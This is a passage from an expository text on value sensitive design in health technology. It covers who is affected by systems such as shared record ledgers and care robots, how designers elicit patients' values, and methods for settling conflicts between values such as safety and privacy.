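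Researchers know least about the children. A three-year-old whom the hospital records today could discover at 18 that a company had trained a commercial system on the footage when the child had no way to object.

De Masi and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Consent should be a continuing process, with separate permission for each use. The hospital might start recording on its own authority, contact the family within 48 hours, and keep every use at the most restrictive setting until the family chooses otherwise.
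- Evaluations should report stress, distress and perceived surveillance alongside technical performance.
- Clinicians should control the footage by default, with access for families, and the hospital should need separate consent to use it for performance figures or for training algorithms.
- Governance bodies should treat children as holders of rights, and should include parents, specialists in paediatric ethics and, where appropriate, young people.

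The paper is more convincing about who is missing than about the remedies. Its evidence on parents comes largely from newborn care, and De Masi and colleagues say that their proposals still need interviews at several hospitals and pilot trials. Some families will be arranging a funeral forty-eight hours after a resuscitation. The restrictive default helps here, since a family that never opens the message has in effect refused. But the paper presents its four positions as directions for gradual improvement, not as conditions for deployment, so a hospital could agree with all of them and still install the cameras before asking anyone.

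A full stakeholder analysis would also include people outside the paper's three groups. For example, the microphone may pick up the family in the next bay, and nobody will think to contact them within 48 hours.

### A list for a shared record

The list below is invented. A hospital, a family doctor's practice and a care home have decided to share patient records and the log of who has accessed them. Each organisation keeps its records in its own database, and a permissioned ledger stores who may see what. Each patient has an access key, a secret code on their phone that they use to grant or withdraw permission.

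| Group | Direct or indirect | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a working key | Direct | They can see and limit who reads their file | They take on work that staff used to do |
| Patients who lose their key | Direct, then indirect | Earlier permissions still let their doctors in | They can no longer withdraw those permissions |
| Relatives | Indirect, unless they act for the patient | They don't have to repeat the history at every visit | The file may mention their own illnesses, and they can't check it |
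| Nurses, doctors and care workers | Direct | They have a fuller history at night | Every file they open leaves a permanent trace that managers may misread |
| The organisations that run the copies | Direct | No single member can secretly change the log | The care home pays for its copy, but the other two can outvote it |
| People without a smartphone | Indirect | Few | Staff may let the paper route lapse |

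A team that works from a list of active users can easily miss people who have lost their keys. These people are likely to be among the sickest patients, because someone who has had a stroke may forget the code, and phones go missing in ambulances. If the organisations offer a way to reset keys, whoever runs the reset desk can get into other people's records and therefore belongs on the list of affected people too.

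Under the priority rule, the team would first consult people who have lost keys, because they are strongly affected, and relatives, because they are numerous. Managers would probably come later, although in practice they are the easiest to meet with.

### A European health data platform

The EU-funded project Smart4Health (2019–2023) took inclusion seriously, but within limits that others had set. Its 19 partners built a prototype platform on which Europeans could collect their health data and share it with doctors or researchers. The project took the four dimensions of responsible innovation as its guiding principles, as Felt set out in its framework for social science and humanities. It also promised co-creation, in which future users would take part throughout development. Social scientists at the University of Vienna ran the co-creation work and later examined it critically.

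An earlier paper by Felt, Öchsner and Rae, *Citizens in Search for a Place in the Digital Health Data Space*, gives the clearest account of who took part. It draws on nine discussion groups and 49 interviews and testing sessions. Eight of the groups and 27 of the individual sessions were with citizens. The rest were with physiotherapists, doctors, nurses and researchers, and mainly provided context. Participants worked through particular situations, such as registering, sharing data with a doctor or deleting data.

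In *Doing co-creation*, Felt, Öchsner and colleagues (2023) also considered people who did not want the platform or had stopped using it. This is unusual, and it is valuable because refusing a technology is one way of criticising it. But some of these people were represented only by others. Participants invented characters they thought the platform would exclude, and project partners recorded why potential users had resisted it.

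The European Commission had defined the problem before any citizen joined Smart4Health. Felt and colleagues analysed its calls for proposals in digital health and found that they presented digital tools as the answer to an ageing population and overburdened health systems. The calls also described health data as a source of growth that Europe was failing to use. When the alternative is the breakdown of health care, people tend to feel that they can't question the funder's definition of the problem. The project also came with existing software, deadlines and performance indicators, which left little room for a change of direction. Its co-creation plan gave future users a part in identifying needs and problems, voicing concerns, proposing requirements and testing, but did not ask them whether to build a platform.

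Some participants questioned whether patients should manage their own files. They thought patients would be doing work they weren't trained for, and one called this "a declaration of bankruptcy of the medical system". The social scientists turned what participants said into user requirements. A requirement can make the platform upload files automatically, but it does little to address the objection that the health service should manage them.

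Participants also wanted to know who would be responsible if something went wrong, and several wanted to keep insurers and drug companies away from their data. But the larger decisions about access were made elsewhere, including in the European Health Data Space Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2025. It sets up ways for policymakers, industry and others to reuse health data. According to Donia, Hoeyer and colleagues, the law received little attention during its development, despite its controversial elements. A discussion group about a prototype could not have made up for that lack of attention.

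### Patients, proxies and staff

Some of the people whom medical technology affects most can't attend a discussion group because they are unconscious, very young or living with advanced dementia. Friedman and colleagues recommend finding representatives from the affected group or, if that is impossible, advocates. Former patients can speak from experience about delirium or intensive care. For advanced dementia, the team will need a proxy, and proxies have interests of their own. A daughter may want a tracking device for her father because worry keeps her awake. The team has good reason to ask what she wants, but it should not record her answer as his. Asking a second proxy who is likely to disagree, such as a care worker who has seen him try to take such devices off, would at least show the team what it doesn't know about his wishes.

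Clinicians can speak for themselves but rarely have the time. If a hospital holds its workshops during shifts and doesn't pay for cover, most of those who attend will be enthusiasts and people with office jobs. De Togni, Catanzariti and colleagues (2026) observe in *REALIGN Toolkit* that there is often no money to involve people while a research project is still being planned, or to keep them involved after the grant ends. Early consultation then depends on people who can afford to take part unpaid.

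Patients also depend on the organisation that is asking for their opinion, so those who will soon be back on the ward have good reason not to criticise its software. An interviewer from outside the hospital may help, as may a written promise that refusing the technology won't affect care.

De Togni and colleagues, a group of social scientists, humanities scholars and technology developers from Europe and East Asia, address such problems in their toolkit for care robots. They criticize developers for often involving users late, when the product is nearly finished and little can be changed, and selectively, which leaves vulnerable groups at the margins. The evidence for late involvement comes mainly from earlier research they cite, while their own three cases are more varied.

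Hyodol, a doll-shaped robot that South Korean programmes present as a grandchild, reminds older people to eat and take their medicines, and lets carers monitor how they use it. By November 2025, more than 12,000 were in the homes of older people living alone. Municipalities and welfare centres mostly choose who receives one, and tend to pick isolated people, often with low incomes and mild depression. When the two-year contract between the centre and the company ends, the user may suddenly lose the robot, and nobody is clearly responsible for long-term maintenance or data. Care workers have had more influence over how people use the robot, and have organised drawing contests and fashion shows around it.

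OriHime, a Japanese robot, lets people who can't easily leave home speak and move remotely, and some use it to work as waiters in a Tokyo café. Its maker has worked with disabled and chronically ill people from the start. It added eye-movement control to make the robot easier to use, and experienced operators train new ones and suggest improvements. The café can't serve anyone without its operators, which probably gives them more influence than an older person has over a robot on loan from the council. The third case, e-VITA, is a European and Japanese project on a virtual coach for healthy ageing. Older adults took part along with nurses and engineers, but the project still concluded that it needed to pay more attention to user-centred design.

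### Inclusion without power

Critics of participation object that including people without giving them power only legitimises decisions already made. De Togni and colleagues report that developers, policymakers and scientists in Europe often use engagement to get a technology adopted. Japanese scholars have coined "ELSIfication", from "ethical, legal and social issues", to describe how humanities researchers who join large technology programmes risk losing their critical stance. A hospital that has already signed a contract for a system can hold three workshops, change the wording of an alert and announce that patients helped to design it. It can then answer later objections by saying that patients were consulted. If the critics are right, a weak consultation can be worse than none because it hides patients' lack of influence, and a patients' group might sensibly decline to take part.

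Defenders of imperfect participation reply that patients will never have as much power as a hospital, so a team that waits for equality will never ask them anything. Friedman and colleagues' motto is "progress, not perfection". De Togni and colleagues quote the sociologist Alan Irwin and others, who described forms of engagement that are "very much less than perfect but still somehow 'good'". Participants also go beyond the agenda and raise points that engineers testing an upload button might not. In the Smart4Health discussions, one complained that people talk endlessly about collecting data, "but deletion is almost never talked about". Another asked whether a state or a private business was behind the platform.

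The strength of this reply depends on who can act on the answers. A platform team can build a way to delete data, so a question about deletion can lead it to reconsider the design. But the team cannot decide whether Europe should hand patients the work of managing records, and the critics are largely right about questions of that size.

Before inviting anyone, a team can list the decisions that are still open, who can change each one, and the date it closes. If a hospital group has already bought its software and can adjust only the alert threshold, it can invite nurses and former patients to help set the threshold and tell them in the invitation that the purchase is final.

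## Finding out what people value and what they mean by it

Once a team knows whom its software or ledger will affect, the team has to learn what those people want the system to protect. This is hard because people use the same word for different things. Friedman and colleagues describe an early study in which web users drew what they understood by a "secure connection". One user drew information being encrypted as it crossed the internet, while another drew a box around a safe place on the web. An engineer who only encrypts the information has not given the second user what that user means by a secure connection.

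### Starting from a list or from people

Designers can begin with a list of values that technology often affects, or ask open questions and see which values come up. VSD's founders list thirteen values, which Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga reproduce with definitions. The right-hand column below uses invented questions to apply the list to the three organisations' hypothetical shared record.

| Value | What it covers | A question about the shared record |
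|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being | Will night staff see the patient's allergies in time? |
| Ownership and property | The right to possess, use, manage, profit from and pass on an object or information | Who may earn money from the data? |
| Privacy | A person's right to decide what others learn about them | Does the care home need the psychiatric history? |
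| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to people or groups | Do the forms have room for every kind of family? |
| Universal usability | Everyone's ability to use the technology successfully | What can a patient without a smartphone do? |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show goodwill and suffer betrayal | Does the patient believe that staff will keep a confidence? |
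| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals | Can a patient refuse to join and still get good care? |
| Informed consent | Agreement by someone who understands, is competent and chooses freely | Does the patient know who will read the file? |
| Accountability | The possibility of tracing an action to whoever did it | Can the patient find out who opened the file? |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration | How will staff greet the patient after reading the file? |
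| Identity | People's understanding of who they are, including how it changes | Can a patient change the name or gender shown? |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind | How many notices will the patient's phone show in a day? |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without harming future generations | How much electricity do three copies use? |

Le Dantec and colleagues argued in 2009 that researchers who start with values taken from theory may miss others. For example, if an interviewer plans to ask about privacy, patients will answer those questions, and the interviewer will report that patients value privacy. Le Dantec and colleagues recommended that researchers study people first and identify values from what they learn.

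Friedman and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that any such list is incomplete and that people can misuse it to promote the listed values over others that matter as much. But they keep the list because it gets designers started quickly and helps justify discussing values in workplaces where nobody normally does. They recommend supplementing it with interviews and similar methods.

A study of surgical patients in Germany gives some idea of what a list can miss. Postoperative delirium is acute confusion that often follows surgery in older people. The right treatment can reverse it, but delay raises the risk of death and lasting cognitive decline. *Design Requirements for Patient-Centered Digital Health Applications* (Leimstädtner, Halzl-Yürek and colleagues, 2025) examines what a digital application for preventing delirium should offer. The researchers first interviewed eight clinicians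 and three patient representatives about the stages a patient goes through. They then telephoned 12 patients over 70 who had recently had surgery and went through each patient's experience stage by stage. Because people may find it hard to name abstract values, the researchers inferred them from the patients' stories.

They arrived at eight values: individuality, empathy, autonomy, sustainability, transparency, consistency, guidance and collaboration. Only autonomy has the same meaning on VSD's list. "Sustainability" here means support that continues after the patient goes home. "Collaboration" means involving relatives, and all 12 patients said a relative had been involved in their hospital stay. A researcher working from VSD's thirteen values might have classed empathy as courtesy, but would have had no obvious category for involving relatives.

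The difference is partly in labels, since another team could have counted guidance as part of human welfare. Open interviews also leave gaps. The eight values don't include bias or the environment, which a patient recovering from an operation is unlikely to bring up. A team can reasonably ask open questions first, then check the list for anything nobody mentioned.

The interviews also revealed a mismatch between clinicians' and patients' accounts that a list of values would not show. Clinicians named the consultation before surgery as the main source of information about delirium, but only two of the 12 patients remembered hearing about it. Some thought the consultation's purpose was to protect the hospital from lawsuits. The patients' poor recall doesn't prove that doctors failed to tell them, since one patient had been in so much pain that any information "disappeared". But another, who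 had had severe delirium, first heard the term from a home care counsellor.

The researchers' treatment of "empathy" is less convincing. One patient had valued a nurse who noticed their confusion and held their hand. In the design requirements, empathy mainly means presenting information in suitable language and with regard for the patient's anxiety. The interviews were part of a project already building a digital system, so they could influence what the application said but were unlikely to lead to a recommendation to hire more nurses.

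### Ways of asking

Researchers also need to record whose values they are writing down. In value source analysis, a VSD method, the team separately lists the values the project has openly committed to, the designers' personal values, and the values of each affected group. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a city planning simulation whose designers favoured environmental protection, although the project had promised to represent other concerns, such as economic development, even-handedly. The team therefore scheduled regular reviews of the design to check that they were keeping this promise. The method needs few resources and works well for spotting when designers mistake their own preferences for those of patients, provided the designers are candid.

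Interviews are best for finding out what people mean by a value and why they hold it. Friedman and colleagues warn against relying on direct questions such as "What is privacy?", because people hold many ideas that they can't state on demand. It usually works better to ask whether it is all right for a system to do a particular thing, and then to ask why. In their example, an older person considering video monitoring at home doesn't mind the family knowing that visitors come, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why, the person explains that there might be a new friend, which is none of the family's business. Without that follow-up question, a designer would know that the person wanted privacy but not why.

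An interviewer can also describe two opposing views and ask which is closer to the person's own. This may help patients who would hesitate to be the first to criticise the hospital. However, interviews take a lot of work to analyse. To compare answers consistently, researchers write a coding manual that defines each category and gives sample quotations. The manual for one study of cameras in a public square ran to 36 pages.

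Value scenarios are short stories about a technology in use, including its effects over many years and on people who never chose it. Designers or the people affected can write them. Researchers asked homeless young people to write about how a mobile phone might keep them safe. One would use it to record police harassment. Another would hold a phone to her ear while hitch-hiking, so that dangerous drivers would leave her alone. A third thought that phones don't keep people safe, because anyone who reports a crime might get beaten up later for snitching. A questionnaire asking whether they valued safety would presumably have missed these differences, because all three would have said yes.

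Mock-ups are good for technology that participants have never used, such as the security systems that Denning and colleagues showed to heart patients. Designers often leave them deliberately rough so that people feel free to suggest changes. Participants can also build their own. *They Make Us Old Before We're Old* (Estrada and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-day workshop at a senior centre in San Francisco on voice assistants for health at home, where 13 older participants made more than 50 prototypes. How much surveillance they wanted depended on who was being watched. Their ideas included a camera to catch caregivers who steal from patients and a feature to stop a health tool from recognising drug use.

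Surveys can show how many people share a view and what they will accept. One way to find those limits is to change a single detail at a time. In a study of public records, researchers asked how comfortable people would be with searches by state, then by city, neighbourhood, home address and full name. A hospital could ask patients how comfortable they would be sharing a list of medicines, then a diagnosis, then a therapist's notes. But a survey only covers the questions its designers thought to ask, so it works better after interviews than instead of them.

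### Helping patients put values into words

German university hospitals use a six- to nine-page form to ask patients on admission whether researchers may use their medical data in future studies that nobody can yet specify. In *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces*, Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn (2024) tried to design a digital version that would help patients decide in line with their values. They worked with a hospital's psychosomatic unit, which treats conditions that involve both mind and body.

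The researchers began with three workshops, one for five patient representatives and two for a total of 11 inpatients. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and discussed it. They then placed the values on a map of the people and organisations that handle the data, and used the map to build a scenario of how data donation ought to work. The exercise gives people several chances to work out what they care about, and in the later stages they have to do more than agree that a value sounds good. Participants complained that hospitals kept asking for consent, that important information was buried in long paragraphs, and that they had too little time to decide. The researchers drew transparency, autonomy and an opportunity for reflection as requirements from these complaints.

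The researchers designed a screen with no preselected answers. After a user made a choice, the screen paused for ten seconds and prompted the user to reconsider. A second version also showed how well the choice matched the user's answers to a privacy questionnaire. They tested these designs online with 227 paid participants who imagined using a fictional health platform. Although the project had started from patients, the researchers tested the designs against only one value, privacy, which they chose because earlier research had found it to be a central concern.

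The researchers scored the mismatch between each person's concern for privacy and the amount of data the person agreed to share, with zero as a perfect match. People who saw the personalised message ended with an average mismatch of 0.54, significantly lower than the 0.62 for those who saw only the general request to think again and answered the questionnaire afterwards. But a third group, who answered the questionnaire before seeing the general request, ended at 0.56, which was not significantly different from 0.54. Most of the gap existed before any message appeared, since the first choices scored 0.56 with the personalised design and 0.61 with the general one. In no group did the match improve significantly between the first choice and the final one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the personalised message helped. If anything improved the match, it may have been mostly answering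 questions about privacy beforehand.

A more basic problem is that the score counts sharing data as a mistake for anyone who values privacy, although someone can care about privacy and still decide that medical research matters more. The standard questionnaire also uses loaded words such as "privacy" and "autonomy", as Leimstädtner and colleagues acknowledge, which may have inflated people's concern.

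Seven experts in medicine, ethics, design and related fields then reviewed the prototype. They advised dropping the score, because calculating it would require processing more personal data than necessary. Medical experts also pointed out that hospital patients might take "values" to mean blood values, and the group suggested "important aspects" instead. The final version asked patients what mattered to them and showed them their answers before they confirmed a decision. The questions followed four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The design therefore relied on a list of values again, though patients could now bring in values other than privacy.

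Twelve inpatients tried this version on a hypothetical decision. They said that seeing their answers again gave them a greater sense of control, and one reread the options and briefly considered a change. Some who already wanted to help research found the process too long, and one only wanted to know where to sign. Another wanted to help others but was put off by uncertainty about the role of health insurers, which "ruined it all". This patient already had clear values but needed information about the insurers, which no exercise in reflection could provide.

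The patients' approval deserves some caution, because medical researchers at the unit had recruited them and their doctors remained available during the sessions. The design team had different people run the test and conduct the interviews, which should have helped a little.

### Security, privacy and trust on a shared ledger

Two studies apply these questions to health ledgers. Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga did a conceptual investigation of what trust, security and privacy mean to LGBTQ+ people aged 65 and over. They drew on existing literature, recruited no participants and built no system. Neumann, Davidge and colleagues held five online focus groups in England in late 2020 for *Examining public views on decentralised health data sharing*. After a pilot with six PhD students, they recruited 30 people through health research charities and patient involvement groups.

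In the technical literature on health ledgers, security mostly means keeping intruders out and preventing tampering, and privacy means controlling who receives the data. Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga found other meanings in research on the care of older LGBTQ+ people. Security can mean a safe space, where people can be open about themselves because the staff understand the discrimination they have lived through. A rainbow flag or a picture of a same-sex couple in the waiting room can help create one. Privacy can mean time alone with a partner or close friends, as well as secrecy about one's gender or sexuality. Trust can mean confidence in a particular doctor. These meanings affect people's health. Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga cite a study in which 29% of LGBTQ+ people delayed or avoided necessary care, compared with 17% of heterosexuals.

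Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga imagine a gay man with dementia who has trouble remembering that he is in a same-sex relationship. Reminders confuse and upset him because they bring back old fears about his sexuality. His partner takes him to medical appointments and prefers that staff not greet them as a couple. Their regular doctor's office knows this, but at a new clinic, staff who have read the shared record welcome them as partners.

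In another of their examples, an older trans man has an unspoken agreement with his doctor. The doctor takes his biological sex into account in medical assessments, always addresses him as a man, and tells nobody else that he is transgender. Once the doctor's practice joins the ledger, every connected service can access this information, whether or not it needs it.

An engineer might not count either case as a security failure, because approved staff open an accurate record that nobody has altered. The system can pass every test for intrusion and tampering and still take away the security the couple had at their old clinic. Staff who read the record learn a fact about the patient without sharing the understanding that had made it safe to tell the first doctor. A note asking staff not to mention the relationship would help with the greeting, but it would also point out the relationship to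 everyone who reads the file.

The third problem that Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga raise is erasure. Some people's gender or sexuality changes as they age, and they may want earlier identifiers removed from their records, which an append-only ledger makes difficult. Designers may be able to reduce this problem by keeping personal details off the ledger, but the focus groups suggest that people will still worry about permanence.

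In a pilot by Neumann and colleagues, participants spent most of their time trying to understand how blockchain worked, despite a short animation that explained the basics. The researchers replaced the animation with stories. In one, a man called Chris, who has a rare liver disease, uses an app to donate his health data, and a smart contract automatically approves sharing it with a research charity. Each group discussed at least two stories, including what information and choices participants would want before using such a system.

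Participants were broadly in favour and especially liked the audit trail, which would let them see who had looked at their records. One called the idea "fabulous". They also liked being able to prove a vaccination or test result to others. Someone with a rare disability, who had taken part in many trials, welcomed automated consent because giving consent repeatedly was "quite onerous".

Some participants feared that they would no longer be able to withdraw from a study, or that a mistake in their records would be permanent. One observed that anonymity offers little protection to someone who is one of only ten people in the UK with a particular disease. Others worried about older people, people without smartphones and people with learning disabilities, or feared that services might start to require people to share their data. Most associated decentralisation with deregulation and unclear responsibility.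 Almost everyone wanted an intermediary, a named person or body to turn to if something went wrong, even though designers often present the removal of intermediaries as an advantage of ledgers.

The researchers repeatedly explained that health data would stay off the ledger, which would hold only permissions and transactions, but people in almost every group still worried about permanence. Neumann and colleagues conclude that designers need to explain data storage better. That is probably right, but some participants had understood the explanation and still wanted to know whether a permanent record of consent could identify them or keep them out of later trials. This is a good question, because an entry showing that Chris joined a liver disease trial suggests that he has liver disease, even if his medical file is stored elsewhere.

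Comparing the two studies is most useful where they disagree. Participants in the focus groups suggested a pop-up to flag any later correction to a record. This makes sense for a wrong blood test, because doctors who relied on the old result need to know. But flagging a correction to the trans man's recorded sex would draw attention to what he wants to keep private. A team that had heard only from the focus groups might have built the flag without noticing this problem.

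Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga's study can help a team decide what to ask about and understand why someone might object to a feature that others like. It doesn't show how many older LGBTQ+ people would object, or whether they would accept the risk in return for better-informed care. Much of the researchers' source material concerns relationships and life in residential care, so they partly infer how it applies to data systems. Of the three problems, only erasure is much worse on a ledger. An ordinary shared database could also cause both unwanted disclosures, and it could provide one of the benefits they mention, that patients would need to disclose their gender or sexuality only once.

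Neumann and colleagues have evidence from real people, but the group was unusual. Participants were already involved with health research and could join a video call, so others represented the people most likely to be excluded. The stories highlighted the ledger's features, and Chris was a "data enthusiast", which may have encouraged a favourable response. Participants also liked the audit trail partly because they knew of nothing comparable in current systems, although an ordinary database can also log access. Their enthusiasm is therefore good evidence that patients want to know who reads their files, but much weaker evidence that they want a ledger.

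A team could turn the couple and the trans man into value scenarios and discuss them with older LGBTQ+ people, which neither study did. It would then need to write down what it learned. Friedman and colleagues recommend a working definition of each important value, no more than a few sentences long. For the hypothetical shared record, one definition of security might be that only approved staff can read an entry and nobody can secretly change it. Another might be that patients can visit a new clinic without strangers acting on something they told their own doctor in confidence. Writing down both would keep the team from assuming that a record that meets the first definition also meets the second, though the team would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

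### Who can't or won't answer

Illness limits who can take part, whatever the method. In the delirium study, the researchers contacted 78 patients and 15 agreed to an interview, but three of those dropped out because their health declined. The researchers had chosen telephone interviews because early contacts with older patients suggested that most would find workshops, printed material and long sessions too demanding. Even so, the patients who took part were probably healthier than those who didn't. Three of the 12 had experienced delirium, and patients with lasting confusion from it would have been the hardest to interview.

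Stigma is harder to detect, because someone who stays silent looks the same as someone who has no concerns. Neumann and colleagues report no worries about sexuality or gender, but few people would explain to strangers on a recorded video call why they want an old name removed from their file. The researchers did offer a text chat for anyone uncomfortable with speaking. Prototypes helped somewhat in the study by So and colleagues, because they gave participants something to talk about other than themselves. Participants discussed drug use, sex, isolation and dementia, and weighed the risk of a leak about drug use against the benefit of telling a doctor, but some were still reluctant to describe their own experiences. In earlier workshops, low-income African American older adults preferred to talk about their community's health rather than their own. Private interviews or anonymous written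 answers may therefore be better for the most sensitive questions, even if groups produce more ideas.

Small samples are good for discovering that a concern exists but bad for ruling one out. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's patients have a serious objection to a shared record, and that a team interviews $n$ patients chosen at random. The probability that the team meets nobody with the objection is

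$$0.95^{n}$$

With 12 interviews this is about 54%, and with 30 it is still about 21%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that people with the objection are as likely as anyone else to take part and will mention it when they do.

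## Deciding what to do when values conflict

A team that asks people what they value will usually find that no single design can satisfy every value. *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024) reviews 115 studies and identifies 44 conflicts between values. The most common, discussed in 16 papers, is between accuracy and transparency, because a model simple enough for a radiologist to follow may make more mistakes. Only 27 papers considered how to settle conflicts in general.

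### Three kinds of conflict

Some conflicts are between people. Felber and colleagues asked older people and carers about Paro, a robotic seal. A nursing home resident thought it might amuse a child but was not for an adult. A professional carer who had seen a programme about its use for people with dementia thought it was "absolutely great" because it brought them joy.

Other conflicts are between values that the same person may hold. One relative told the researchers that it would be a great relief to be able to locate a grandmother who had fallen in a forest, but also found the tracking "very surveilling".

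People can also agree on a value but disagree about what it means. One older person rejected a care robot as childish, while another would have preferred a nice robot to an unpleasant carer who was only there for the money. Felber and colleagues treat both as views about dignity, so a designer who learns only that residents want dignity still doesn't know whether to build the robot.

Different remedies suit different kinds of conflict, so it helps to identify which kind the team has. Further interviews can clear up a disagreement about meaning. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon give the example of privacy from a home robot, which might mean that it stays out of the bedroom or that it saves no recordings. Once the team knows this, it can often provide both. But the relative with the grandmother already understands both values, so interviews won't help. When a resident and a carer want different things,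 someone has to decide whose wishes give way, which raises the question of who has the authority to do so.

### Ways of settling a conflict

The most attractive option is to redesign the system so that it serves both values. This is why Friedman and Hendry prefer the term "value tensions" to "trade-offs". In a trade-off, supporting one value means supporting the other less, whereas someone who sees a tension will keep looking for a design that supports both. The wristband for heart implants was such a design, because it kept strangers from accessing the implant while letting emergency staff do so.

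Felber and colleagues suggest a similar solution for the carer who resented taking blood pressures and the older person who valued the visits. Sensors would take the measurements, and the carer would commit to spending the time saved on another activity with the same person, such as physical exercise. This could work, but if the care home later loses a member of staff, it will probably cut the exercise first, because the exercise was only promised while the sensors are under contract. To serve both values, the home would have to put those hours in its staffing plan.

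Sometimes a team can avoid the conflict by asking what a value is for. Sendak and colleagues, who worked on a tool for detecting sepsis, argued in 2020 that a hospital can achieve some of the aims of explainable AI without an explainable model. If doctors want explanations so that someone will be accountable for mistakes, the hospital can make a named person responsible for acting on each alert. However, a patient may want an explanation because the decision is about them, and making someone responsible for the alert won't satisfy that patient.

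Designers can also address a value conflict by making settings adjustable. A navigation aid for people with dementia could guide one user step by step and let another wander more freely. This works well when users want different things, but it helps less when one person wants both freedom and safety. Somebody also still has to choose the setting. If a daughter chooses it for her father, the family has to resolve the conflict instead of the designers.

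When no redesign serves both values, the team has to compare them. It could rank them, for example by always putting safety before privacy. Ranking is quick and easy to explain, but it tends to give absurd results. There is nearly always some way to make a person slightly safer, so a team that applied this ranking strictly would hardly ever consider privacy.

Weighting is less rigid. Burmeister, who has written about assistive technology for dementia, favours a weighted-point method in which groups of stakeholders score the options. Suppose that a team scores two invented designs for a tracking app from 0 to 10. Continuous sharing of a person's location gets 9 for safety and 2 for privacy. Sharing it only after an alert gets 7 for each. If safety has weight $w$ and privacy has the rest, continuous sharing wins only when

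$$9w + 2(1-w) > 7$$

which means that $w$ must be greater than about 0.71. This is useful to know, because people who disagree about the exact weights may still all put safety below 0.71. But the calculation assumes that a point of safety and a point of privacy are comparable amounts of something. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit can measure them, and privacy and safety may well be.

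The team can avoid part of this problem by setting a minimum threshold for each value, which every acceptable design must meet. If the minimum for privacy is 5, the team rejects continuous sharing even if it scores 10 for safety. (These thresholds are separate from the score at which a predictive model raises an alert.) Thresholds are good for protecting people from very bad results, but they don't help the team choose between two designs that both pass. If no design passes, someone has to lower a threshold or abandon the project.

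People have to set the ranks, weights or minimums in all these methods, which is one reason to use deliberation. In a citizens' jury, a group of members of the public hears from experts, discusses the question over several days and gives a verdict. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two such juries to weigh accuracy against explainability. Jurors generally favoured accuracy in the healthcare scenarios, but gave explainability at least as much weight in some other settings. Most respondents to a survey on the same question would have answered without having thought about it before.

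Deliberation is a weak way to resolve value conflicts when some participants control the money. Felber and colleagues cite earlier research in which economic values, such as lower costs, took priority over other values when they conflicted. A hospital finance director who must approve every purchase can refuse one even if everyone else in a workshop supports it.

Friedman and Hendry also describe two ways to proceed without settling the conflict. People can agree on an action for different reasons, as when conservative Christians and environmentalists both support protecting nature. Or the team can wait, in case someone has a better idea or people's values change. Waiting is easier with technology that users can adapt later, but it is not neutral if the existing system is already harming one side.

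### Value dams and flows

Value dams and flows is a more mechanical method, which Miller, Friedman and colleagues introduced in a 2007 study of a company's groupware. A value dam is a feature that some people, even a few, strongly oppose. A value flow is a feature that many people want. A design team first removes or changes the dams, then prioritizes the flows among the remaining options. The reasoning is that a small group of determined opponents can stop a system from working, whereas a feature that most people only mildly like is seldom essential.

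The team has to choose a cut-off for each. If $f$ is the share of respondents who favour a feature and $d$ is the share who strongly object, then the feature is

$$\text{a flow if } f \ge F, \qquad \text{a dam if } d \ge D$$

where $F$ and $D$ are the cut-offs.

In an invented example, a team designing an app for people with dementia asks 40 respondents about sharing the person's location with family. Twenty-eight favour it, six strongly object and six have no strong view. If a feature is a flow when at least 60% favour it and a dam when at least 10% strongly object, location sharing is both, at 70% and 15%.

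The team shouldn't build the feature as it stands, but dropping it would ignore a large majority. So the team asks the six people who objected for their reasons. Four don't want relatives to be able to watch them all day, one is worried about a stored history of visits, and one doesn't want any tracking at all. The team changes the feature so that the app shares a location only when the person presses a button or has not come home by a time they chose. The person picks which relative receives the location and is told each time the app shares it. The app deletes the location the next day.

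When the team shows the new version to the same 40 people, 26 (65%) favour it and three (7.5%) strongly object, so the feature has changed from a dam to a flow. Two relatives have withdrawn their support because they wanted to be able to check at any time. The person who objects to all tracking still objects, so the team should let users turn the feature off.

The result depends heavily on the cut-offs:

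| Flow cut-off | Dam cut-off | Original feature | Redesigned feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Both | Both |
| 60% | 10% | Both | Flow |
| 60% | 20% | Flow | Flow |
| 75% | 10% | Dam | Neither |
| 75% | 20% | Neither | Neither |

With a dam cut-off of 20%, the team would have built the original feature without asking anyone why they objected. With a cut-off of 15%, the outcome would depend on whether the rule was "15% or more" or "more than 15%". The method doesn't specify cut-offs, so a team should set them before it sees the answers. Otherwise it can pick cut-offs that let it build what it already wanted to build.

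Forty people is also a small sample. If they were a random sample of future users, six objectors would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 29% of users objecting, so the true share could be above or below a 10% cut-off.

Combining the answers of different groups is a more serious mistake. Suppose that 30 of the 40 respondents are relatives and 10 have dementia. Of the relatives, 27 favour the original feature and none strongly object. Of the people with dementia, one favours it and six strongly object. In total, 28 still favour it and six strongly object, but 60% of the people whom the app would track are strongly against it. A team should calculate the shares for each group separately, especially when one group benefits and another loses privacy.

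Even then, the method counts objections without assessing the reasons behind them. If six nurses strongly object to an access log because they like to look up their neighbours' records, the log counts as a dam. Most people would say these objections should count for nothing, but the team needs a reason from outside the survey to dismiss them.

### A dementia app in Denmark

Cenci and colleagues (2023) faced the same conflict between safety and privacy while designing a smartphone app for people with dementia in Denmark, and dealt with it through discussion instead of cut-offs. The app tracks where a person goes and uses AI to detect unusual movements as they happen, such as an unfamiliar route.

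*Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* describes a project with 41 participants, including people with dementia, relatives, volunteers, dementia coordinators, health professionals, local officials, AI specialists, social scientists and philosophers. The researchers called the people with dementia "citizens" instead of patients, which fits the project's aim of a more democratic design. The main values that came up were safety, privacy and social support.

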